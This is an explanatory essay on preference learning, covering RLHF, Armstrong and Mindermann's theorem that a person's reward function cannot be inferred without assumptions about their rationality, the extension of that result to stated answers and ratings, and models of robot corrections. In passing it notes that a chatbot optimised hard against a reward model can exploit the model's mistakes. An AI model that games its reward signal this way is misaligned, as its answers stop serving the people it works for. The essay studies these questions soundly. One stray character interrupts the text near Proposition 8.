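# Why Stated Preferences, Pairwise Comparisons and Language Also Require Assumptions About Human Rationality

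## Background: learning what people want, and the impossibility result for observed behaviour

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do or say. Much chatbot training depends on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical case from a public dataset called PRISM. Someone asked two language models who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, Zuma's successor, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

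A system that trains on this choice will learn to score answers like GPT-4's more highly. It is less clear what the person valued. They may have known the right name and wanted to see it, or they may not have known it and liked the longer answer or the cautious tone. They may also have been tired and clicked on whatever came second. The click is the same in each case, so inferring what the person valued requires an assumption about how their wants produced the click.

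A reward function assigns each outcome or course of action a number for how much the person wants it. A system observes only feedback, which is anything the person does or says that it treats as evidence of the reward function, such as a click, a demonstration or a sentence. The human model is the assumed rule by which the person's reward function produces their behaviour or answers. One human model is that people always pick the answer they value more. Another is that they usually do, but make more mistakes when the two answers are close in value.

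### How chatbots learn from raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train a chatbot on such choices. Developers begin with a language model already trained to predict text, and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, and people compare them. The developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its answers score well with the reward model. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the fine-tuned version, because optimising strongly for the score can lead it to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

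Liu and colleagues explain that the method uses comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In production, teams rarely run the stages only once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems that rely on this approach. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection".

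A reward model is a network that predicts a person's choices, and it is distinct from the person's reward function. Its scores estimate that function only if the assumed human model is right. This is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Researchers first met the difficulty when studying people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from behaviour. Economists do much the same and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that both assume people choose so as to maximise their expected reward given their beliefs, with random shocks explaining whatever looks inconsistent. Models based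 on this assumption can work very well. In the largest real application known to Rawat and Rust, researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

Drivers choosing a road are a favourable case, though. People also procrastinate, misjudge odds and forget in systematic ways, so random shocks describe their errors poorly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system can learn about a person's reward function when it does not know how rational the person is.

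Their set-up is generous to the system. A policy, written π, is a complete account of what the person does in every situation. The human model, which they call a planner and write p, takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so the person's behaviour is the human model applied to the reward function:

p(R) = π

They call a pair (p, R) compatible with the person's behaviour if it satisfies this equation. They then suppose that the system already knows all of π and how the world responds to every action, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing from further observation. The remaining task is to split π into p and R.

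### Every reward function fits every policy

By Theorem 1 of the paper, this split is never unique. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a human model p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes two lines. Let p be the rule that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem fixes the human model p instead. If p can produce the policy π, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. Together, the two halves show that behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function and very little on the human model. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if no other value would produce the same observations, however many they collect. Without an assumption about p, a person's reward function is not identifiable from what they do, and the same argument applies to what they say.

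The ambiguity does not depend on implausible human models, such as one that ignores its input. An appendix to the paper gives a more ordinary example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. The only hand that would beat hers is four tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and has concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice is rational under both accounts, and apart from the reward they differ only in how she estimates Bob's cards.

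Armstrong and Mindermann grant that, in practice, anyone would try to settle the question by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. But they argue that an observer who interprets her behaviour this way is already making many assumptions about how people work. Reading her thoughts would also help, but only if the observer could tell which events in her brain were estimates of the cards and which were wishes, and that too requires interpretation.

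Even a full listing of an agent's program can fail to show what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's informal post on the same result, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, and then presses another. The intervention might be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, it might free the agent from tiresome obligations so that it can do what it wanted all along, or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. The program is identical in all three cases. Some readers objected that so simple a device has no preferences, any more than a retractable pen does. They may well be right about the device, but Armstrong answered that many human values, the ones people have not examined closely, are swayed by circumstance in much the same way.

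Averaging over human models does not get round the theorem either. The probability of a policy given a reward function is then

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

with the sum running over all human models. The last factor, P(p), is how likely each human model was before any behaviour came in, and until somebody supplies it the left-hand side has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless one adds a further premise.

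### The half-maximal regret bound

The paper rules out finding a course of action that is tolerable under every candidate reward function, which might have let a system act without knowing the true one. It relies on a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents that see a distorted version of their true reward.

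The result concerns regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would earn under the true reward function and the reward the system's own policy earns. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best possible policy gets a total reward of M, the worst gets m, and the system's policy gets V. If R is the true reward function, the system's regret is M − V. If −R is, every total changes sign, so the best policy gets −m, the system's policy gets −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever V is, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound. With ten decisions, each worth between −1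 and 1, M − m can be 20, and then no policy can guarantee a regret below 10.

This is a worst case, and the theorem does not establish how often a system would do so badly. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since an observed reward that can be distorted in any way has no effective connection to the true reward. They took this as a reason to state precisely how the two are related.

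### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Theorems of this kind, known as No Free Lunch theorems, are common in learning theory and seldom cause much worry. People usually get around them with Occam's razor, by giving simpler explanations more weight before looking at the data. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that a person who wants ordinary things and makes ordinary mistakes is not a simpler explanation than the strange pairs Theorem 1 allows, even though it sounds like one.

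They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of a thing. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. The complexity of a pair (p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both p and R.

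Three pairs, which they call degenerate, are compatible with any policy π:

- In the indifferent pair, the reward function is zero everywhere and the human model returns π regardless. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- In the fully rational pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever action the person in fact takes and 0 to every other, and the human model picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wanted every slip and every missed train.
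- In the fully anti-rational pair, both signs are reversed. The action the person takes has reward −1, the others have 0, and the human model picks the lowest. Everything the person does is a mistake.

All three degenerate pairs have very short programs once π is given. Applying p to R yields π for any compatible pair, including the one that a sensible observer would endorse. The shortest program for any compatible pair can therefore be turned into a program for a degenerate pair by adding one line that applies p to R and another that wraps the resulting policy in one of the three forms above. The new program is only slightly longer, so each degenerate pair lies within a small constant of the lowest complexity that any compatible pair can have, which is Proposition 7 of the paper.

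Proposition 8 is, to my mind at least as a matter of logic, the more damaging of the two.

 它

If (p, R) is the pair that a sensible observer would endorse, we can define −p as the rule that flips the sign of a reward function and then applies p. Applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π. The pair (−p, −R) therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program differs from the original by only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For example, someone who wants health, company and money, and pursues them imperfectly, can also be described at nearly the same length as wanting illness, loneliness and poverty, and failing to get them in ways that produce the same behaviour.

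Both propositions have proofs, but the proofs depend on the programming language used to measure length. One could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every rival needs an enormous program. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above add no more than a small amount c. They admit that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem, and they leave the size of c to intuition. The size matters because a common way of weighting explanations by simplicity halves the weight for every extra bit of program, so a difference of twenty bits means odds of about a million to one. Two minus signs should add far fewer than twenty bits in any ordinary language.

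The remaining step has no proof. Conjecture 9 in the paper is that the sensible pair is not merely tied with the degenerate ones but clearly more complex, so that Occam's razor would count against it. The support for this is qualitative:

- A sensible pair has to put numbers on people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full human model would have to contain the strength of that effect for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
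- Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person according to the order of the questions. Choosing one sensible pair therefore adds information that is not in π.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences for a very long time without finding one.

The last of these is weak evidence, as the authors concede. But the case against Occam's razor would hold even if the conjecture were false, because Proposition 8 does not rely on the conjecture.

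A different measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. The fully rational pair looks slow to run, since its human model must consult the whole policy once for every available action, so a penalty on running time might seem to rule it out. In an appendix, the authors sketch a proof that the indifferent pair survives such a penalty, and that the other two also survive if the human model can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard cases, but the authors expect that others would satisfy any required ratio of complexity.

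### Ambiguities that do less harm

Reward functions are ambiguous even when the observer knows that a person is perfectly rational. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of this ambiguity. One, which they call representational, arises because multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what is best to do. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents.

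The other source of ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental, is that one environment may not reveal enough about what a person wants. For example, two people who want different things can take the same road if there is only one. The remedy is to observe the same person in other environments. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can choose these environments freely, the number needed to recover the reward function up to rescaling grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

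Something similar holds if the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its reward. (In a sequence of decisions, long-run reward takes the place of immediate reward.) An observer can assign a bonus to each state, then add the discounted bonus for each state the person enters and subtract the full bonus for the state they leave, without changing the predicted behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data from a single environment removes this ambiguity. The altered reward function can give wrong predictions once the environment changes. But Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward function up to a constant.

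All of these remedies assume that the human model is known. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing the model, and observing the person in new environments need not reduce it. The indifferent pair fits whatever the person does in the new environment, and the negated pair still predicts the same behaviour as the original.

A good fit does not show that the human model is right, either. A model can fit the data and still be misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters describes the process that produced the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a Boltzmann-rational account exists for any policy that gives every action some chance. The reward function it yields is well defined but need not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of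 each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, and the model reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. This is the fully rational pair again with some noise added, and it treats every habit as something the person wants.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. For example, if someone pays more for chocolate after thinking of a high number, calling this an error requires a normative assumption. Under the fully rational pair, the same purchase satisfies an unusual taste, and no record of purchases refutes this interpretation.

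People evidently make such assumptions about one another. They often agree about what a friend wants and where that friend goes wrong, although the theorem applies to people as well as to machines. The authors infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

Perfect rationality is too strong an assumption for inferring preferences from behaviour, and so is Boltzmann rationality, which leaves no room for systematic bias. Simplicity alone is too weak. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed an intermediate assumption, that people learn. If a small child is offered a cupcake and a cricket fifty times, and by the end reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, then under this assumption the child prefers cupcakes and the early tries at the cricket were mistakes. This is much weaker than assuming rationality, but it is still an assumption about the child, and the fifty trials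 would look the same if it were false. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about the human model and the reward function would make it possible to infer the rest from data, but they largely leave finding those assumptions to later work.

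## The mathematical argument: why asking people does not escape the result

If a system cannot tell what people want by watching them, the obvious remedy is to ask. One reader of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that people constantly volunteer the missing information, for instance by saying that if they were more rational they would be exercising and not watching television. That remark seems enough by itself to identify exercise as something the person wants and television as a mistake. And anyone who insists that they do want things seems to refute the indifferent pair.

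Armstrong replied that making a remark is also a behavior. A system can use the remark only with information about whether the speaker is telling the truth, which the remark alone does not provide.

### Answers as actions

In Theorem 1, a policy π gives the person's action in every situation. Suppose each situation is a question, including its wording, the options on offer and anything said beforehand, and each action is an answer. Then π lists the person's answers to every question they could be asked. The human model p becomes an answering rule, which takes the person's reward function R and returns such a list. For example, an honest customer's rule might be to name the drink with the higher reward, while a polite guest's might be to name the drink the host seems to have ready.

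For any pattern of answers π and any reward function R, let p be the rule that gives the answers in π whatever the reward function is. Then p(R) = π, so R fits the answers. This restates Theorem 1, because the original proof does not depend on whether actions are movements or words.

A situation can include everything that led up to it, so the answer to a follow-up question such as "Did you really mean that?" is another entry in π. The theorem is stated for people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting also covers behaviour that looks random. The same proof works if π gives the probability of each answer.

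Applied to speech, the degenerate pairs describe odd but consistent speakers. The indifferent speaker wants nothing and recites a script that includes claims to want things. The fully rational speaker wants to say exactly those words and does not care about the consequences. The negation of an honest speaker always claims to want the opposite of what they really want, and when asked, denies lying, as an honest speaker would.

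Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same obstacle without the theorem. He imagined giving a system unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asking it to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem and thought it was still far from solved. The approach he examined lets the system ask clarifying questions, but the table already contains every answer, so asking gives the system no new information. He argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person. A system meant to do better than the person needs information about which parts of their behaviour to overrule, which a more accurate model doesn't provide.

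### Coffee or tea

Suppose a café asks a customer every day whether she would like coffee or tea, and she says "coffee" on 80 per cent of days and "tea" on the rest. The log-odds of "coffee" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two chances, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386.

If she is Boltzmann-rational, the constant that multiplies each reward is called the rationality parameter, β, and it measures how reliably she names the drink she values more. Dividing one chance by the other and taking the logarithm leaves β times the gap between the two rewards. She may also have a habit of saying "coffee" that has nothing to do with the drinks, perhaps because it comes first on the menu. If h is the strength of the habit, then

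β × (reward of coffee − reward of tea) + h = 1.386

This is one equation with three unknowns. Some of its solutions are:

| β | Habit h | Reward gap, coffee minus tea | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.386 | Coffee |
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | Coffee, by half as much |
| −1 | 0 | −1.386 | Tea, but she tends to name the drink she likes less |
| 1 | 1.886 | −0.5 | Tea, slightly, but the habit usually wins |
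| 0 | 1.386 | Any number | Anything at all |

Every row predicts "coffee" on exactly 80 per cent of days. Ten thousand answers would determine the log-odds to within about 0.05, but all five rows would still fit equally well.

The first two rows differ only in the unit of reward. This difference doesn't matter if the café has one customer, but it does if two customers want the last cup and the café needs to know who wants it more. Under the third and fourth rows, the café should serve a different drink. The third row is implausible, but the fourth describes something people do.

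The café could test for the habit by printing "tea" first for a month. If she then says "coffee" less often, the order of the menu affects her answers. The café needs another premise, though a very safe one, to conclude that the order doesn't affect what she wants to drink. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* describes rationality as mainly a theory about what doesn't or shouldn't matter, and this premise is a small part of such a theory.

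People may also have no fixed strength of preference between two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people who can rank some pairs of options but find others incomparable. Suppose coffee is better for waking the customer up, tea is better for her stomach, and she has no settled view of how to weigh one against the other. When the café makes her choose, she adopts some weighting each time, and on four days in five it favours coffee. She is fully rational, but her answers look like those of someone who prefers coffee and makes a mistake every fifth day. The 80 per cent then measures how often she adopts a weighting that favours coffee, and no single number describes how much more she wants coffee than tea.

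An answer, then, does not show that the person had a preference. *A short dialogue on comparability of values* gives the example of a person in a room with two buttons, one for "one mile is heavier than one hour" and one for the reverse. The person could press either button, and nobody would infer that they had a view on which is heavier.

### Labels, lies and threats

Rohin Shah, who edited a 2018 series of posts on learning human values, states the general point in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, where he counts both what people say and what they do as behaviour. He was hopeful about assuming that inferences from speech and from action should mostly agree, but that assumption would have to be added to the data.

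People who propose asking humans what they want usually know that answers can mislead, and suggest training the system to discount lies and biases. *Normative assumptions* considers doing this with a database of statements in which the false ones are labelled. Armstrong objects that the labels are human answers too. If a person says "I am not racist" and then adds that the previous statement was true, the second statement is no more reliable than the first. If other people supply the labels, the system relies on one group's biases to correct another's. Armstrong grants that all training data consists of human answers of some sort, and that some ways of collecting and combining them work better than others.

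His other example, clickbait, shows how such judgements enter ordinary engineering. Suppose a social media company wants to remove clickbait from its feed. Its programmers collect examples, train a network on them, label the clear cases among the posts it finds, retrain, and stop when the results look right. They would build a detector for photographs of dogs in much the same way. Clickbait, however, is roughly whatever people are likely to click on and would not, in the end, want to see. The company can record what people click on, but the programmers rely on their own sense of what other people want every time they label a post or decide that the classifier is good enough.

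Armstrong thinks this is perfectly legitimate, because programmers and users mostly judge alike. He advises programmers to be aware that they are doing it and to look out for cases where users would judge differently. He also expects such a detector to generalise badly to unfamiliar material, since the judgements behind it work well only in familiar situations.

In another of Armstrong's cases, the conclusion about what a person wants depends heavily on the assumed answering rule. Someone is ordered at gunpoint to report that they are maximally happy, and they comply. The report is a lie under any sensible rule, but under the rule that people's reports are always true, the person greatly enjoys being held at gunpoint. Armstrong's opponent doubted that a system using the second rule would try to extract such reports, because under that rule reports only reveal existing wants. Armstrong partly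 agreed, but answered that the system would still conclude that people like this treatment and would then act in much the same way.

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper treats coercion more formally, with the same result as for Armstrong's button-pressing agent. A person's behavior with and without coercion does not determine whether coercion changes what they want or makes them act against wants that stay the same.

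### Why people understand one another anyway

People work out what others want all the time, and they seem to be good at it. If someone guesses what a friend wants, the friend will often confirm the guess, and the guess will help predict what the friend does next. Armstrong conceded that this is a very strong argument against his result.

To explain this, he supposes that people share an evolved capacity for empathy that varies little between them. Two observers of the same friend therefore reach similar conclusions, and so does the friend, who applies the same capacity to thoughts the observers cannot see. The capacity to predict behaviour evolved alongside empathy and uses its conclusions, so the predictions also tend to be correct. A commenter under Shah's post suggested, similarly, that people simulate one another on similar brains, and cited as evidence the greater trouble they have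 with someone whose brain works unusually. On either explanation, people agree because they start from the same assumption.

In *Preferences as an instinctive stance* Armstrong goes further and argues that having a certain preference is not a fact about a person, but an interpretation others choose to adopt. The theorem shows only that behaviour does not determine the reward function, which is compatible with there being a fact about what the person prefers. One critic compared a person's values to the files on a computer. A complete simulation of the circuits would contain no reference to files, so an argument like Armstrong's could seem to prove that computers do not have any. The critic thought a rough definition of values would be enough, for example that what a person does serves their values better than most other things they could have done. This is a good reply to the claim that preferences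 are only an interpretation, but it does not conflict with the theorem, because the rough definition is itself an assumption about how wants produce behaviour.

It is easier to notice a shared assumption by imagining someone who lacks it. Armstrong describes an alien visitor who has decided that people are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, and that calm private talk is a social convention. She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then obey them, so their conduct matches the public version. If someone takes her aside and patiently explains that she has it backwards, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. Shouting it in a public square hardly helps, since other people are shouting other things, and a calm opinion that someone shouts for her benefit sounds insincere. She interprets every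 correction with the rule that needs correcting. (One reader wasn't sure that the alien was wrong, because some people only say what they mean when they are worked up.)

### Whether speech is special evidence

Speech is meant to inform a listener, while most other behaviour is not. A customer says "coffee" so that the café staff know what to bring, but people seldom drink coffee to inform an observer. This is a reason to give words more weight, provided the speaker knows what they want and wishes to share it. Formal models of speakers include assumptions like these, but they differ in what the speaker is assumed to be trying to convey.

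Those conditions are easier to check for statements about facts. A reader suggested that the alien could find a fact that people had a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements were more often true. This test would not work for wants, because there is no independent record to compare the statements with. *Using lying to detect human values*, another of Armstrong's posts, proposes that developers train a system to recognise lies about facts and then run it on what people say about their values. This assumes that people lie about both in the same way. Armstrong finds that plausible because people's own values feel like facts to them, so lying about either should produce the same grimaces and hesitations.

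A commenter on the post pointed out a gap in the proposal. Even a perfect lie detector would miss many people who claim a value they do not have, because they are not lying. Someone may sincerely believe that they are kind and love animals, and fail to notice the times they act otherwise.

People's views of their own rationality are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and when the researchers argued for one side, some changed their minds. A system that relied on people's judgments of their own mistakes would therefore need a rule for whether to use the judgments they made before or after hearing the argument.

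In practice, words do not always carry more information than choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared instructions that people wrote for an AI agent with choices the same people made. As few as two choices had as much predictive value as a written prompt, largely because people found it difficult to put their preferences into words. People also often picked the method that was less accurate for them. These results concern prediction, so they do not show whether the choices reflected what people valued or only their consistent mistakes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), however, found that stated preferences in the PRISM data do carry information about how people judge AI responses, but that what they convey depends on what is measured.

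### Whether science has the same problem

Evidence never singles out one theory, but science still works. One critic argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would apply just as well to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws acting on a starting state. Nobody concludes that physics is impossible just because the same history also fits an empty starting state with laws that list everything that happens, or a starting state that already contains the whole history with laws that do nothing.

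Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, and that the equivalent here is predicting what a person will do or say, which ordinary methods can handle. Dividing the predicted behavior into wants and mistakes is a separate step. With unlimited data and reasoning power, physicists would be finished, but anyone trying to learn what people want would still have to take that step. The critic responded that physicists need a division too, because they use laws to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

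That narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. If two sets of laws predict the same result for every experiment anyone could perform, choosing the wrong one makes no practical difference. The customers in the table all give the same answers to the café's question, but some of them want tea, so choosing the wrong explanation of their answers can mean serving a customer the wrong drink.

The critic had more success against the claim that sensible explanations of people are more complex than degenerate ones. The paper gives reasons to think that a sensible pair is complex, but it does not show that the pair is more complex than the shortest program that generates the person's behaviour. That program might work by computing what the person wants and how they pursue it. If so, the sensible pair would be slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs built out of it, and an honest speaker would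 be simpler than one who inverts everything, but only by the length of two minus signs. If that comes to three bits, the usual weighting favours the honest speaker by eight to one, and further answers cannot improve those odds because both speakers give the same answers.

### How much has to be assumed

Perhaps it is enough to assume that people mostly say and choose what they want. A commenter under Shah's post described two people running businesses, one who pursues profit and one who pursues losses but gets everything backwards, and doubted that they differed in any relevant way. Someone replied that the second description is false, because there is a strong prior reason to think people pursue what they want. The difference matters once a system tries to help each owner get what they want, because it would raise the first owner's profits and ruin the second owner's business.

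This modest assumption rules out the customer with a negative β and the speaker who inverts everything. It does not determine the size of the reward gap or identify the exceptions that the word "mostly" allows. For example, many people say every evening that they want to go to bed on time, and then stay up playing video games. Either the statement or the playing could be the exception, and we cannot tell which by counting the evenings.

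The theorem proves that some assumption is necessary, but that assumption can still be plausible, and in everyday cases it is. For example, one of the safest assumptions we can make about people is that customers usually name a drink they want. The evidence is less encouraging on whether anyone can state the assumptions in enough detail for a machine to use them.

*Normative assumptions* illustrates the difficulty with three versions of a sale. In the first, the buyer hears a random number in a quiet classroom and offers more if the number is high. In the second, the seller either compliments or insults the buyer, who offers more after a compliment. The third is like the second, except that the buyer knows the encounter will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong predicts this behaviour and did not run the experiment. He would call the first response a bias, the third perfectly rational and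 the second something in between, and most people would probably agree. But the product is the same each time, so a rule that classified the responses this way would need a lot of information about which things people think should affect a price. A commenter added that someone who enjoyed being swayed by random numbers might reasonably pay for the experience. Calling the response a bias therefore depends on knowing that people don't generally care about such experiences.

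Armstrong guesses that a system would need only a few such assumptions, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. Everyday cases may make the job look easier than it is, because what people say, what they choose and what they later regret roughly agree in familiar situations. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, he expects them to disagree in extreme situations, where their earlier agreement gives no reason to trust one over another. People might even want an AI to bring about such situations. A world without absolute poverty, for example, would be extreme by the standards of the world in which human intuitions formed.

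## Corrections, ratings and the off switch: the assumptions written out

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) tried to state the missing assumptions in enough detail for a robot to use. They used one formula to describe nine kinds of feedback from earlier research, including pushing a robot's arm, switching the robot off, praising it and writing a reward function for it by hand. They treated each piece of feedback as a choice that tends towards higher reward, even when the person would not think of it as a choice.

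### The formula and its three ingredients

A designer has to supply three things. The choice set, C, contains the options the person supposedly chose from. In a comparison these are the two items on the screen. But someone who shoves a robot's arm has never seen a list of other possible shoves, so the designer has to imagine one. The grounding, ψ, is the assumed map from each option to the behaviour it stands for. A reward function scores behaviour, so a shove or a sentence has no score until somebody decides what behaviour it represents. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better options, as it did for the café's customer. The chance that the person picks option c is then

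P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for many behaviours, as the sentence "avoid the rug" does, the average of their rewards takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

The robot learns by starting with a list of candidate reward functions and a weight for each. It multiplies each weight by the chance that a person with that reward function would have given this feedback, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. That chance depends on what the person could have chosen instead, so a designer who assumes the wrong options leads the robot to a different conclusion from the same data. Jeon and colleagues call unobserved choice sets "risky" for this reason.

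### Good enough on average

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form of the choice probabilities by starting from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. They model a person whose choices earn, on average, the best available reward minus a shortfall ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average, so they select the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out, on the principle that it adds no information beyond the average. This is the Boltzmann pattern, and each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. As ε shrinks to zero, β grows without limit. When ε is as large as random choice would make it, β is zero, and for larger ε, β is negative.

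The derivation is correct, but it describes what an observer should assume when they know only the average. Suppose a person can send a robot down three paths worth 0, 1 and 2, and their choices average 1.5. In the maximum-entropy pattern, they choose the best path 61.6 per cent of the time, the middle one 26.8 per cent and the worst 11.6 per cent, with β at about 0.83. Someone who never picks the worst path and splits evenly between the other two also averages 1.5, as does someone who picks the best path three times in four and otherwise the worst. All three are good enough on average, and the derivation gives no reason to think that real people resemble the first. An observer who also knew that people favour the path on the left should use a different pattern. An observer also can't measure how far a person's average falls short of the best possible without already knowing the rewards.

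*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the same form in a different way. Its main requirement is that the odds between two options should depend only on the gap between their values, and so should not change when other options are added or removed. If better options are also more likely, the rule must be exponential, but only when there are at least three options. With two, any rule that makes the better option more likely meets the requirements. The off switch and the choice between reward and punishment both have two options, so this argument does not support the exponential for either. Pitis also offers the requirement as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, not as a finding about people.

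The requirement can describe people badly when options resemble one another. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of someone who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right by equally good routes, and so has a one-half chance of going left. If the designer's choice set contains three similar routes on the right, the predicted chance of going left falls to one quarter, even though the person hasn't changed.

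### Physical corrections

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) assumed that people push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. Robot controllers traditionally treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In a user study, participants taught a robot arm the correct task by pushing it, and they preferred robots that learned from their pushes. If someone stumbles against the arm, the assumption fails and the robot learns a preference from an accident.

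A push happens at one moment, whereas the reward function scores a whole path. Jeon and colleagues ground the push by finding the path closest to the original that has the same start and end and passes through the point to which the person moved the arm. What counts as closest depends on a matrix, A, which ties neighbouring points together so that the path bends smoothly. Leaving out the terms that hold the ends in place, the grounding is

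ψ(push) = original path + A⁻¹ × push

The choice of matrix A determines how long a stretch of the path a push changes. Designers can pick A by hand, compute it by optimisation or learn it from human data (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*). Suppose a person presses the arm down because they want it low only while it passes under a shelf. The smoothed path is also low before and after the shelf, so the robot may learn that the person likes low paths in general.

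The choice set matters just as much. Jeon and colleagues include every push the person could have made. If a robot carries a mug 60 centimetres above a table and a highly rational person presses it down to 40, the robot infers that they want it at about 40, since they could have pressed further. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for corrections but allows only two options, the original path and the corrected one, a version that Jeon and colleagues list separately as "improvement". The robot then learns only that the person prefers 40 to 60. If reward falls off evenly on either side of the ideal height, the ideal could be anything below 50, including 10. People may well stop pushing early because the arm is heavy. Losey and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a penalty for the person's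 effort, but someone has to choose its size.

One push also changes several things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. They simulated a case with a cup beside the laptop and generated the corrections themselves. None of their models learned that the laptop was what mattered when the corrections only moved the robot. When the corrections moved the laptop and left the robot's path alone, one model came close to the right answer. Losey and colleagues address the problem by updating only the feature most strongly associated with the push. This assumes that the person intended only one effect of the push, instead of all of them.

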